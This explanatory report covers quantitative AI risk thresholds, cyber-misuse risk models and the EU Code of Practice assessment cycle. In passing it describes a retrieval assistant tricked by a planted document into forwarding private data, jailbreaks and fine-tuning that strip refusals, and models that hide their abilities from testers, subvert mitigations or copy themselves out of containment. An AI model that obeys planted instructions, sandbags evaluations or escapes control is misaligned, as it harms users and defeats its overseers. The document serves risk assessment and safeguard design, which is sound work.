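Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk level and control level) determine the third. A developer could in principle choose its tolerance, measure the model's risk level and work out how strong the controls have to be. But according to Campos and colleagues, few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so the controls are more or less fixed and the developer can only limit the model's capability.

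Campos and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control. Containment prevents theft of the model's weights and, for a model that acts on its own, prevents the model itself from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters and checks on customers' identity, limit what users can do with the model. The third kind, assurance processes, provides positive evidence that the model won't do harm. Developers need this evidence past a certain level of capability, when they can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do harm. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

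Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, since they can often predict a model's abilities from its planned computing power. Starting early allows time to build secure storage for weights, which is slow work, and avoids setting the control level in the week before a launch. Testing still has to continue during training and after release.

The scheme provides a rule for safeguards but not the numbers needed to apply it. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk below the tolerance.

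### A worked example

The arithmetic that links a limit to safeguards is short. All the numbers here are invented.

- Attempts at a catastrophic attack: 0.2 a year, or one every five years
- Chance that an attempt succeeds: 0.5% without the model, 2% with it
- Events that the model adds: 0.2 × (2% − 0.5%) = 0.003 a year
- Limit on the addition: 0.0001 a year
- Share of the addition that may remain: 0.0001 ÷ 0.003 = 3.3%
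- Share that safeguards must remove: 96.7%

If the tests missed part of what the model can do, and aided attempts succeed 6% of the time, the model adds 0.011 events a year and safeguards must remove 99.1% of them. The limit allows safeguards to let through about one in 30 of the added events in the first case, but only one in 110 in the second. Safeguards built for the first case would therefore leave 3.7 times the permitted risk in the second.

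| Change to the example | Added events a year before safeguards | Share safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 96.7% |
| Unaided success is 0.1%, not 0.5% | 0.0038 | 97.4% |
| Aided success is 6%, not 2% | 0.011 | 99.1% |
| Attempts number 2 a year, not 0.2 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| Attempts number 0.02 a year, not 0.2 | 0.0003 | 66.7% |
| The model also attracts attackers, doubling attempts to 0.4 | 0.007 | 98.6% |

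The estimate here depends heavily on the aided success rate, which a developer can test, and on the number of attempts, which a developer can't test. The unaided success rate has little effect.

The estimate is also sensitive to a third input, the effectiveness of the safeguards. Removing 96.7% of the added risk is much harder than refusing 96.7% of dangerous requests, because attackers can rephrase a refused request. If each new wording had an independent 3.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 wordings would have about an even chance of success. The developer therefore has to estimate what share of determined attackers would fail altogether. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3.3% would succeed, testers would need to simulate about 90 independent attackers and see every one fail. The stricter standard would require about 330, and real attackers might still be more skilled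 than the testers.

### Broad coverage with wide bands

Nuclear analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to combine the failure rates of components. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a catalogue of an AI system's characteristics and what it could affect.

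The catalogue has four main headings: the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life where harm could occur. An assessor takes one entry at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor then looks at pairs of entries, since a model that knows about computer security is more worrying if it also has privileged access to a network. Both steps consider harm from competence as well as from error, because a model that plans well but doesn't understand side effects could skilfully carry out an unsafe plan.

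For each danger, assessors trace a path from the system to the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI assistant consults. The assistant later retrieves the document, follows an instruction hidden in it and forwards private data to an outsider. Assessors should also work backwards from the harm, which may reveal causes they would otherwise miss.

The likelihood of the scenario, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises the calculation, is a product of three probabilities:

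P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, then combine them in a matrix with ten levels of risk. They use a workbook to collect the results into a report card, along with the evidence and assumptions behind each result. They express uncertainty through the width of the bands and this written record.

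Wide probability ranges reflect how little data there is, but they can leave assessors unable to tell whether the risk is below the limit. In a hypothetical case, the capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that misuse causes harm is also between 1% and 10%. The scenario's probability is then between 0.01% and 1%. A limit of 0.1% falls inside that range, so the assessor cannot tell whether the model passes.

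Wisakanto and colleagues accept this drawback to cover more dangers. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to a narrower one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* counters that their approach may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The approach seems best suited to finding risks a company has overlooked. A developer whose model is close to its limit needs a narrower estimate.

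### From test scores to yearly losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which also came from SaferAI, makes the opposite choice and examines a few scenarios in detail. It has six steps:

1. The analysts choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, they could combine types of attacker, target and method in 560 ways. They keep a small number that are realistic, have mostly happened before and would probably change with AI.
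2. They divide each scenario into four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They split the chance of success further into the stages of the attack.
3. They estimate every input for a world without useful AI, from incident reports and other records.
4. They pick a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to represent the AI model's ability.
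5. They ask experts how each input would change if attackers had a model that could reliably do every task up to a certain difficulty.
6. They combine the answers into a range of yearly losses.

In step 5, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the extremes. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them privately. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. The procedure can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario from people who understand both AI and the relevant field.

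Step 6 uses the ordinary rules of probability. If an attack needs every stage to work, the analysts multiply the chances of the stages. If an attack can succeed by either of two independent routes, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

Because each input is a range, the analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value for every input, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together, which widens the distribution.

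This gives a different answer from taking the midpoint of the two earlier requirements. In the worked example, a developer who thought aided success was equally likely to be 2% or 6% would expect the model to add 0.007 events a year, the average of 0.003 and 0.011. Safeguards would have to remove 98.6% of that. Removing only 97.9%, the midpoint, would leave one and a half times the permitted risk.

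The analysts estimate what share of the wider risk their scenarios represent and set the threshold at that share of the overall limit. They then calculate how much mitigation each scenario needs and compare it with what the safeguards achieve. Setting the threshold is difficult because scenarios have to be narrow enough to estimate, and narrow scenarios cover little of the total risk.

### Nine models of cyberattack

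In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs, through ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure, to espionage by the most capable states. They measured risk as expected losses in dollars a year, and divided the attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics.

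The study used two benchmarks to measure the AI models' ability. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. The study compared three scenarios: one without useful AI, one with the best scores of October 2025 (about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench), and one in which models could do every task. Models have improved since then, so the second scenario is now out of date.

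Expert time was the main constraint. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

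At the October 2025 level, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the risk from phishing rose the most. Estimated risk was higher still when the models could do every benchmark task. No single input accounted for most of the increase. In some scenarios AI brought in more attackers, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts wrote that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average if the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses. At least part of the fall therefore came from the method, so it is not good evidence that AI had made state espionage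 less dangerous.

In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

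The human experts' results were also heavily skewed. A few simulated losses were so large that the average was higher than at least three-quarters of all the simulated losses. A developer who compared a typical simulated loss, rather than the average, with a limit on expected losses could approve a model that exceeded the limit.

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full use of the model, either by breaking its safeguards or by altering a model with downloadable weights, so their figures are not estimates of residual risk. They suggest multiplying their figures by the chance that an attacker gets such access, but left this factor out because determined attackers could still jailbreak leading models. That was reasonable for a first attempt, but it omits the input that a developer controls most directly. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and think the results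 are more useful for choosing which risks to tackle first.

### Updating the estimate

In January 2026, researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, including all five who wrote the 2025 threshold recommendations, published *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. The paper reviews the cyber thresholds in companies' frameworks and finds that many rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence. Google's threshold, for example, refers to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, which leaves the reader to decide what is sufficient.

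The Berkeley researchers propose building thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. The inputs can include benchmark scores, red-teaming results and information about real attacks. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates those that depend on it. SaferAI's cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley researchers emphasize continual revision more.

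An invented trial shows how the developer in the worked example can update its estimate. Before the trial, the developer considers aided success rates of 2% and 6% equally likely. It then gives 100 volunteers a substitute task exactly as hard as the attack, and five succeed. That result is about 4.6 times as probable if the true rate is 6% as it is if the rate is 2%, so the probability of the 6% rate rises from 50% to 82%. The expected addition rises from 0.007 to about 0.0096 events a year, and the share that safeguards must remove rises from 98.6% to 99.0%. The developer can keep updating its estimate after release, and does not have to wait until it is certain of the rate.

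The Berkeley researchers use phishing as their case study. AI can make false messages more convincing, tailor them to the victim, automate the sending and increase their number, while defenders can use AI to catch more of them. Treating each effect as a variable makes it possible to estimate whether better filters offset better messages. The nine SaferAI models leave out defenders' use of AI, on the assumption that attackers adopt new tools faster.

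The Berkeley researchers propose a method for constructing thresholds but no single definitive threshold. Phishing, unlike a biological attack, happens often enough to supply data for the network.

The field is still small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, describes two current proposals: SaferAI's scenario method and the use of Bayesian networks to set thresholds.

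### Whether the numbers deserve trust

The data are poor even for cybercrime, the best-documented case. Criminals rarely disclose failed attacks, and companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations or never notice them. Murray and colleagues found that published figures for the same quantity could differ widely. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks limits how high the attack rate without advanced AI can plausibly be, but provides little evidence about how many people would try with better tools.

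Expert opinion fills the gaps, and the nine specialists often disagreed. Their estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, and varied most when the hypothetical AI was most capable. The width of an expert's stated range was also an unreliable sign of how far their estimate was from the group's average. The correlation between the two was only 0.38 on average and close to zero for one expert. Another problem was that one expert apparently ignored the baseline for an input and gave a figure three times lower.

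A benchmark score is also an indirect measure of what a criminal could do. The exercises are tidier than a company's network, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Phishing, which showed the largest increase in risk, depends on that ability, so its estimate relies on a judgement about what else a model good at technical exercises can do. Once models can complete every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is more dangerous.

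The most serious errors affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model hides it, every estimate that depends on those tests will be too low. Analysts do not yet include the probability of this as an input, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that it will outweigh any other input once they do. In the worked example, the change in aided success from 2% to 6% is an error of this kind, and running more scenarios wouldn't reduce it.

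Long chains also magnify small mistakes. If experts overestimate each of ten stages by 10%, the product is 2.6 times the correct value. Multiplying can also give the wrong result when the inputs affect each other. An attack that is more likely to succeed will probably attract more attackers, but SaferAI's method does not connect the two.

Rare disasters are also hard to capture, because the experts give a range for average damage, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they think about averages. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean losing $10 million every year or having a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and a regulator might accept only the first. SaferAI's researchers say their method probably understates total risk where extreme losses matter, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

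For these reasons, a figure such as 96.7% is less exact than it looks. In the worked example, if the number of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten, the requirement could be as low as 66.7% or as high as 99.7%. A manager who sees only the 96.7% figure may think that a safeguard measured at 97% is sufficient.

The reply is that a company that refuses to give numbers still makes the same assumptions without stating them. Suppose it releases a model because filters that stop 95% of the added risk seem adequate. If it would accept at most 0.0001 additional events a year, it has assumed that the model would add at most 0.002 without the filters. Outsiders can't dispute that assumption unless someone writes it down. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, and a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than one that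 it will rise "significantly".

It is also hard to show with a written argument that residual risk is below the limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that most work on AI scenarios has gone into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the reader is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

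This reply justifies making estimates and publishing them with their ranges, but not letting a single estimate decide a release. Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability tests for now still looks sound. A sensible use of the calculation is to find out which assumption the decision depends on. If a model passes only when attacks are assumed to be rarer than one in five years, the company should disclose that assumption. The EU's Code of Practice now calls for developers to estimate risk in some form.

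### Checks against events

Nobody has yet shown that these models predict real losses. SaferAI's researchers say there is too little data on harm caused by AI to validate the models, and have relied on smaller tests. In one, they altered three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber model, wrote false justifications for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about the review, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors are easier to catch than errors the whole field shares.

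They also found that the language model's estimates were consistent across benchmarks. They recognise that agreement between two methods is weak evidence, because both could be wrong.

The laboratory trial described in the previous section provides a more demanding check. In that trial, 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks, against an average forecast of 27%. Forecasters therefore overestimated the success rate, a direct input to this kind of calculation, by a factor of about five. If aided success in the worked example were 1.2% instead of 6%, safeguards could let through nearly eight times as large a share of the added risk without exceeding the limit. Forecasts could be too low elsewhere, and forecasters of AI progress have often underestimated it.

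Real attacks confirm some of the assumed pathways. The Berkeley researchers cite two cases reported by Anthropic. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Both cases show that AI can do much of an attacker's work, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate without knowing how many others tried and failed.

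SaferAI's researchers plan to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, and then compare them with the results. One of their risk models also predicts that, once AI models can complete every task in BountyBench, the average criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt the victim's data. Security companies could check this forecast. If no such rise appears, the risk model is probably wrong. The cause of a rise would be harder to establish, because AI models, criminals' methods and companies' defences are all changing at the same time.

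## The EU Code of Practice and its assessment cycle, 2025

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for comparing risk with a limit. A developer identifies severe risks, estimates them, decides whether they are acceptable, and starts again when something changes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

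### Who the chapter applies to

The chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider, under the AI Act, is a company that puts a model on the EU market. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

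Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties in Article 55 of the Act bind every such provider, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other providers must show it by other means. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also hosts the official copy of the chapter. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories acknowledge in the final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

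Twenty-one companies on the Commission's list have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

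The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations within a few years, so it might soon cover models well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the most advanced models. They also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

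### From an "unacceptable" level to acceptance criteria

Drafting the Code took nine months and several rounds of comments. Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers had to define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identified. At least one tier had to mark a level that would be unacceptable, "potentially in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations". Providers also had to write down the conditions under which they would not proceed because their mitigations were insufficient. This was close to the intolerable-risk threshold in the Seoul commitments.

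The commitments in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, referred instead to "pre-defined systemic risk acceptance criteria". METR's template framework for developers kept the older phrase for a while, defining an "unacceptable systemic risk tier". In August, METR (2025) released a new version based mainly on the final chapter.

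| Version | What the provider defines | What it does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | At least one tier of unacceptable risk for each risk | Does not proceed if mitigations cannot keep the risk below that tier |
| Third draft | Acceptance criteria, fixed in advance | Uses the comparison to "inform" its decision |
| Final text | Acceptance criteria, normally with measurable tiers | Proceeds only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable |

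The change is partly presentational, since any rule for accepting a risk implies a point at which the provider rejects it. But it also matters when a provider can't tell whether a risk is acceptable. Under the second draft, the provider might have argued that it was free to go ahead, whereas the final text requires it to determine first that the risk is acceptable.

In other ways, the drafters loosened the text. The second draft called for risk tiers on a fixed scale, comparable across companies where possible. It also told providers to follow any guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on choosing an unacceptable level. The final chapter has no common scale and mentions the AI Office's guidance only as a general aid to interpretation. The drafters had already removed numerical targets in the third draft, including one for 75% of the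 evaluations in a provider's report to have high scientific validity.

The list of risks that every provider must assess also became shorter. The second draft would have required every provider to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final text, discrimination is one of many examples that a provider considers when it draws up its own list.

### Identifying the risks

A provider begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the provider will carry out the procedure and sets out its acceptance criteria. The framework must also include an estimate of when the provider will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The provider must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

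Commitment 2 covers risk identification. The provider lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using incident reports and what it knows about similar models. It then considers each risk's sources and characteristics, such as whether the harm could spread faster than anyone could respond or be impossible to reverse. It keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

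It must also assess four specified risks, named in Appendix 1.4, whatever else is on its list:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for a novice to produce.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
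- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber offence scenario, for example, a small criminal gang might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it. The chapter lets the provider choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as they are "appropriate".

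### Analysing the risks

Under Commitment 3, the provider analyses every risk it has identified, in five overlapping parts:

1. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from incident databases, expert interviews and forecasts.
2. It runs evaluations of what the model can do and how it tends to behave.
3. It models the risk, building on its scenarios.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
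5. It monitors the model after release.

The rules for evaluations are the most demanding. Testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, for example with fine-tuning and extra tools, and must minimise the chance that the model hides what it can do. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most risks and methods. The laboratory trial of virus-making skills described earlier lasted eight weeks, so a provider that allowed only the suggested minimum would have to rely on quicker tests or on trials of an older model.

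Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider may go without them if it searches early and finds no one qualified, but it must then treat their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The rules for estimation are much looser. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". This reflects how uncertain even careful numerical estimates still are. But the AI Office can't tell whether one company's "moderate" means the same as another's "critical" unless both define the words.

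After release, the provider watches for signs that its estimate was wrong. It might collect users' complaints, search malware for signs that the model was used, or pay people to report faults. It must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

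### The acceptance test

The test in Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define tiers for each of the four specified risks. Each tier must be measurable and stated in terms of what the model can do, although the provider may add the model's behavioural tendencies, estimates of risk or other measures. A tier defined as "takes over 30 of 100 test networks without human help" would be measurable, unlike one defined as "dangerous hacking ability". For other systemic risks, the provider may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit them.

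At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a provider whose model passes its top tier has to write a new one. This rule doesn't require the provider to stop at any particular point, and the provider could set the new tier very high.

Koessler and colleagues had recommended a similar approach in 2024, deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair for the code. The chapter adopts the capability tiers but does not require the provider to derive them from a numerical risk limit, although the provider must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable.

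A model's capability tier isn't enough to determine whether the model is safe to release with mitigations in place, and the Seoul commitments left this gap open. Signatories have to fill it by describing in their frameworks, at least in outline, which mitigations each tier requires and why a model with those mitigations would be acceptable. Samwald and colleagues don't use the second draft's term "residual risk", but providers still have to judge that risk.

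The provider must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, and justify that decision separately. Several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. If each of the four specified risks had an independent 0.5% chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2%. A provider that would accept 0.5% for one risk might not accept 2% overall. The chapter contains no method for combining the risks, and a provider that has only rated each one "moderate" can't do this calculation.

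Finally, the provider must apply the criteria with a safety margin, because the model could become more dangerous after the assessment, for example if someone connects it to better tools. The assessment could also be wrong because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and users might get around the mitigations or the model might subvert them.

The second draft called for a "considerable" margin, whereas the final text calls for one appropriate to the risk. The chapter mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration, so providers can still use their own history to set the margin. For example, a company whose earlier models typically gained eight points on a hacking test in the six months after release would struggle to justify a two-point margin.

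### When a model fails the test

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule therefore covers models the provider uses only internally, as well as those already on sale. It also applies if the provider can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

The provider must fix the problem before proceeding. As necessary, it keeps the model off the market, restricts who may use it, or withdraws or recalls it, though recall is of little use for models with downloadable weights. It also adds safety or security mitigations and then repeats the whole procedure, starting with risk identification. Starting over is sensible because a mitigation can create a new risk.

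The chapter gives examples of safety mitigations and lets the provider choose among them:

- filtering harmful material out of the training data
- monitoring and filtering users' requests and the model's answers
- training the model to refuse some requests
- releasing the model in stages, for example to vetted users first
- giving other people tools to defend themselves against misuse
- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
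- ways to identify AI agents and track incidents involving them
- newer methods, such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The safeguards a provider chooses must withstand attacks, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it.

Security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised use. The provider sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The third draft required at least level three of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The final text sets no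 fixed level but lists measures that a provider may replace with others that achieve the same aims. The listed measures include a register of every stored copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and isolating the model so that it can't copy itself elsewhere.

A provider is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This is a narrow form of marginal-risk reasoning, since the provider still has to show that the risk of misuse of its own model is acceptable.

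### How often each assessment happens

The provider repeats different parts of the work on different schedules.

| Assessment | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Lighter evaluations | At trigger points the provider sets in advance |
| Full assessment | Before release, after a material change, and at least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Framework review | At least every 12 months after release, or sooner if the provider has reason to doubt the framework or its own compliance with it |

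**Lighter evaluations** are quick tests, often automated, that a provider runs during development and after release. It might run them at fixed dates, whenever training compute doubles, or before it gives more users access to the model. The second draft suggested testing at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute during training. In the final text, the provider chooses its own trigger points and justifies them. If a result is worrying, the provider investigates further or begins a full assessment.

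A full assessment covers every step from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, although the provider can reuse earlier work that is still valid. The provider reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. In the report, it must explain why the risks are acceptable, state how large the safety margin is, and compare the risks with and without the mitigations. It must also state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

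If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must assess the model again. Measure 7.6 gives other reasons for reassessment, such as new tools, a serious incident involving a similar model, and research showing that the original tests were misleading. When the provider makes the change, it must finish the assessment before customers receive the new version. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish.

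A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The exception for unchanged models is questionable, because a model can become riskier as attackers learn to use it better. The provider would still have to reassess the model if it had reasonable grounds to think its justification had failed, so the exception mostly affects slow changes that no single event reveals.

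**The framework review** concerns the provider's procedures more than any one model. The provider checks whether these procedures will suit the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. It also records any time it didn't follow them and why, and plans how to avoid future lapses.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. A provider has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

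### Models that are similarly safe or safer

Full assessments are expensive, and many new models are small variations on old ones. Appendix 2 therefore lets a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also have no known difference that would make it more dangerous, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.

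If a model qualifies for a given risk, the provider needn't hire outside evaluators for that risk or give them free access after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly update. The provider still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks to know whether the model qualifies.

The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before 10 July 2025. The provider must also know the model's design and safeguards well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. These conditions largely prevent a company from using a rival's closed model as its reference, because the company would not know enough about that model. The conditions are weaker for older models, which can serve as references without having been through the procedure.

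The "risk creep" described earlier is also possible here. The chapter doesn't clearly prevent a provider from using a model that qualified by comparison as the reference for the next one. If each model were slightly more capable than the last, the final one could differ considerably from the one that was fully tested. A provider could avoid this by always comparing new models with the last fully tested one. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

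### One model through the cycle

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. A provider measures cyber offence by how many of 100 simulated company networks a model can take over without human help. Its framework has three tiers:

- **Tier 1, 10 networks:** the provider monitors how customers use the model.
- **Tier 2, 30 networks:** the provider must be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of skilled attackers could get past the safeguards.
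- **Tier 3, 60 networks:** the provider knows of no adequate safeguards and will not release the model.

Earlier models gained up to eight points after release as people connected them to better tools. The provider therefore treats a model as having reached a tier once it comes within ten points of it.

In quick tests during training, the new model takes over 6 networks, then 15, then 22. The last result is within ten points of tier 2, so the provider starts testing its safeguards. In the full assessment, the model takes over 24 networks. This result is in tier 1, but the margin raises it to tier 2. Twenty of 100 simulated attackers get past the filters. The other three specified risks are acceptable, but cyber offence is not, so the provider can't release the model.

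The provider drops its plan for a general release and decides to offer the model only to verified security companies. It trains the model to refuse more kinds of attack and adds a filter that examines whole conversations, because attackers had been splitting their requests into harmless-looking pieces. It then returns to identification, where its staff notice a scenario that didn't exist before, in which a criminal steals a security company's login. The provider makes customers sign in with a physical key and includes stolen accounts in the next test.

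| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Networks taken over | 24 | 24 |
| Tier after the safety margin | 2 | 2 |
| Simulated attackers who get past the safeguards | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Decision | Not acceptable | Acceptable for vetted customers |

The model is as capable as before, but the safeguards now narrowly meet the standard for its tier. If two of the 100 attackers had succeeded, the provider would have been less than 95% confident that the true success rate was below 5%. The provider also checks that the other risks and the overall risk are still acceptable, then releases the model to the security companies. Its Model Report states that the justification would fail if someone published a reliable way to bypass the filters.

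Four months later, the provider wants to add a tool that lets the model run its own programs for hours at a time. In a quick test with the tool, the model scores 52 networks, which is within ten points of tier 3. The provider has to complete a full assessment before customers can have the tool, and its own framework would not allow the release. It keeps selling the version without the tool.

### Who decides what is acceptable

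The provider in this example chose every important number. If it had set the threshold for tier 2 at 40 networks, the model would have stayed in tier 1 and gone on general sale after the first round, even though one in five skilled attackers could defeat its filters. The main criticism of the chapter is that the provider writes the test, sets the margin and grades its own result.

Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* made a related complaint about the third draft, whose safety section used the word "appropriate" 107 times. The magazine found most of the draft's requests sensible but thought it left the hardest questions for later, including who would decide what "appropriate" meant. The final text's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, through best practice or something better, and defines best practice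 as what providers themselves accept as working best. A provider can therefore defend a lenient choice by pointing out that its competitors do the same, although the duty to keep its framework at the state of the art is supposed to require more.

There are good reasons not to write a number into the code. Nobody has established the right level, and a capability limit would soon be out of date. A Cybench score chosen as the limit in July 2025, for example, would already need to be replaced.

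Defenders of the chapter can also reply that written criteria reduce the temptation to explain away a bad result, because a company must either meet the criteria it set or explain why it changed them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the code, predicted that the final text would move companies towards safer practices.

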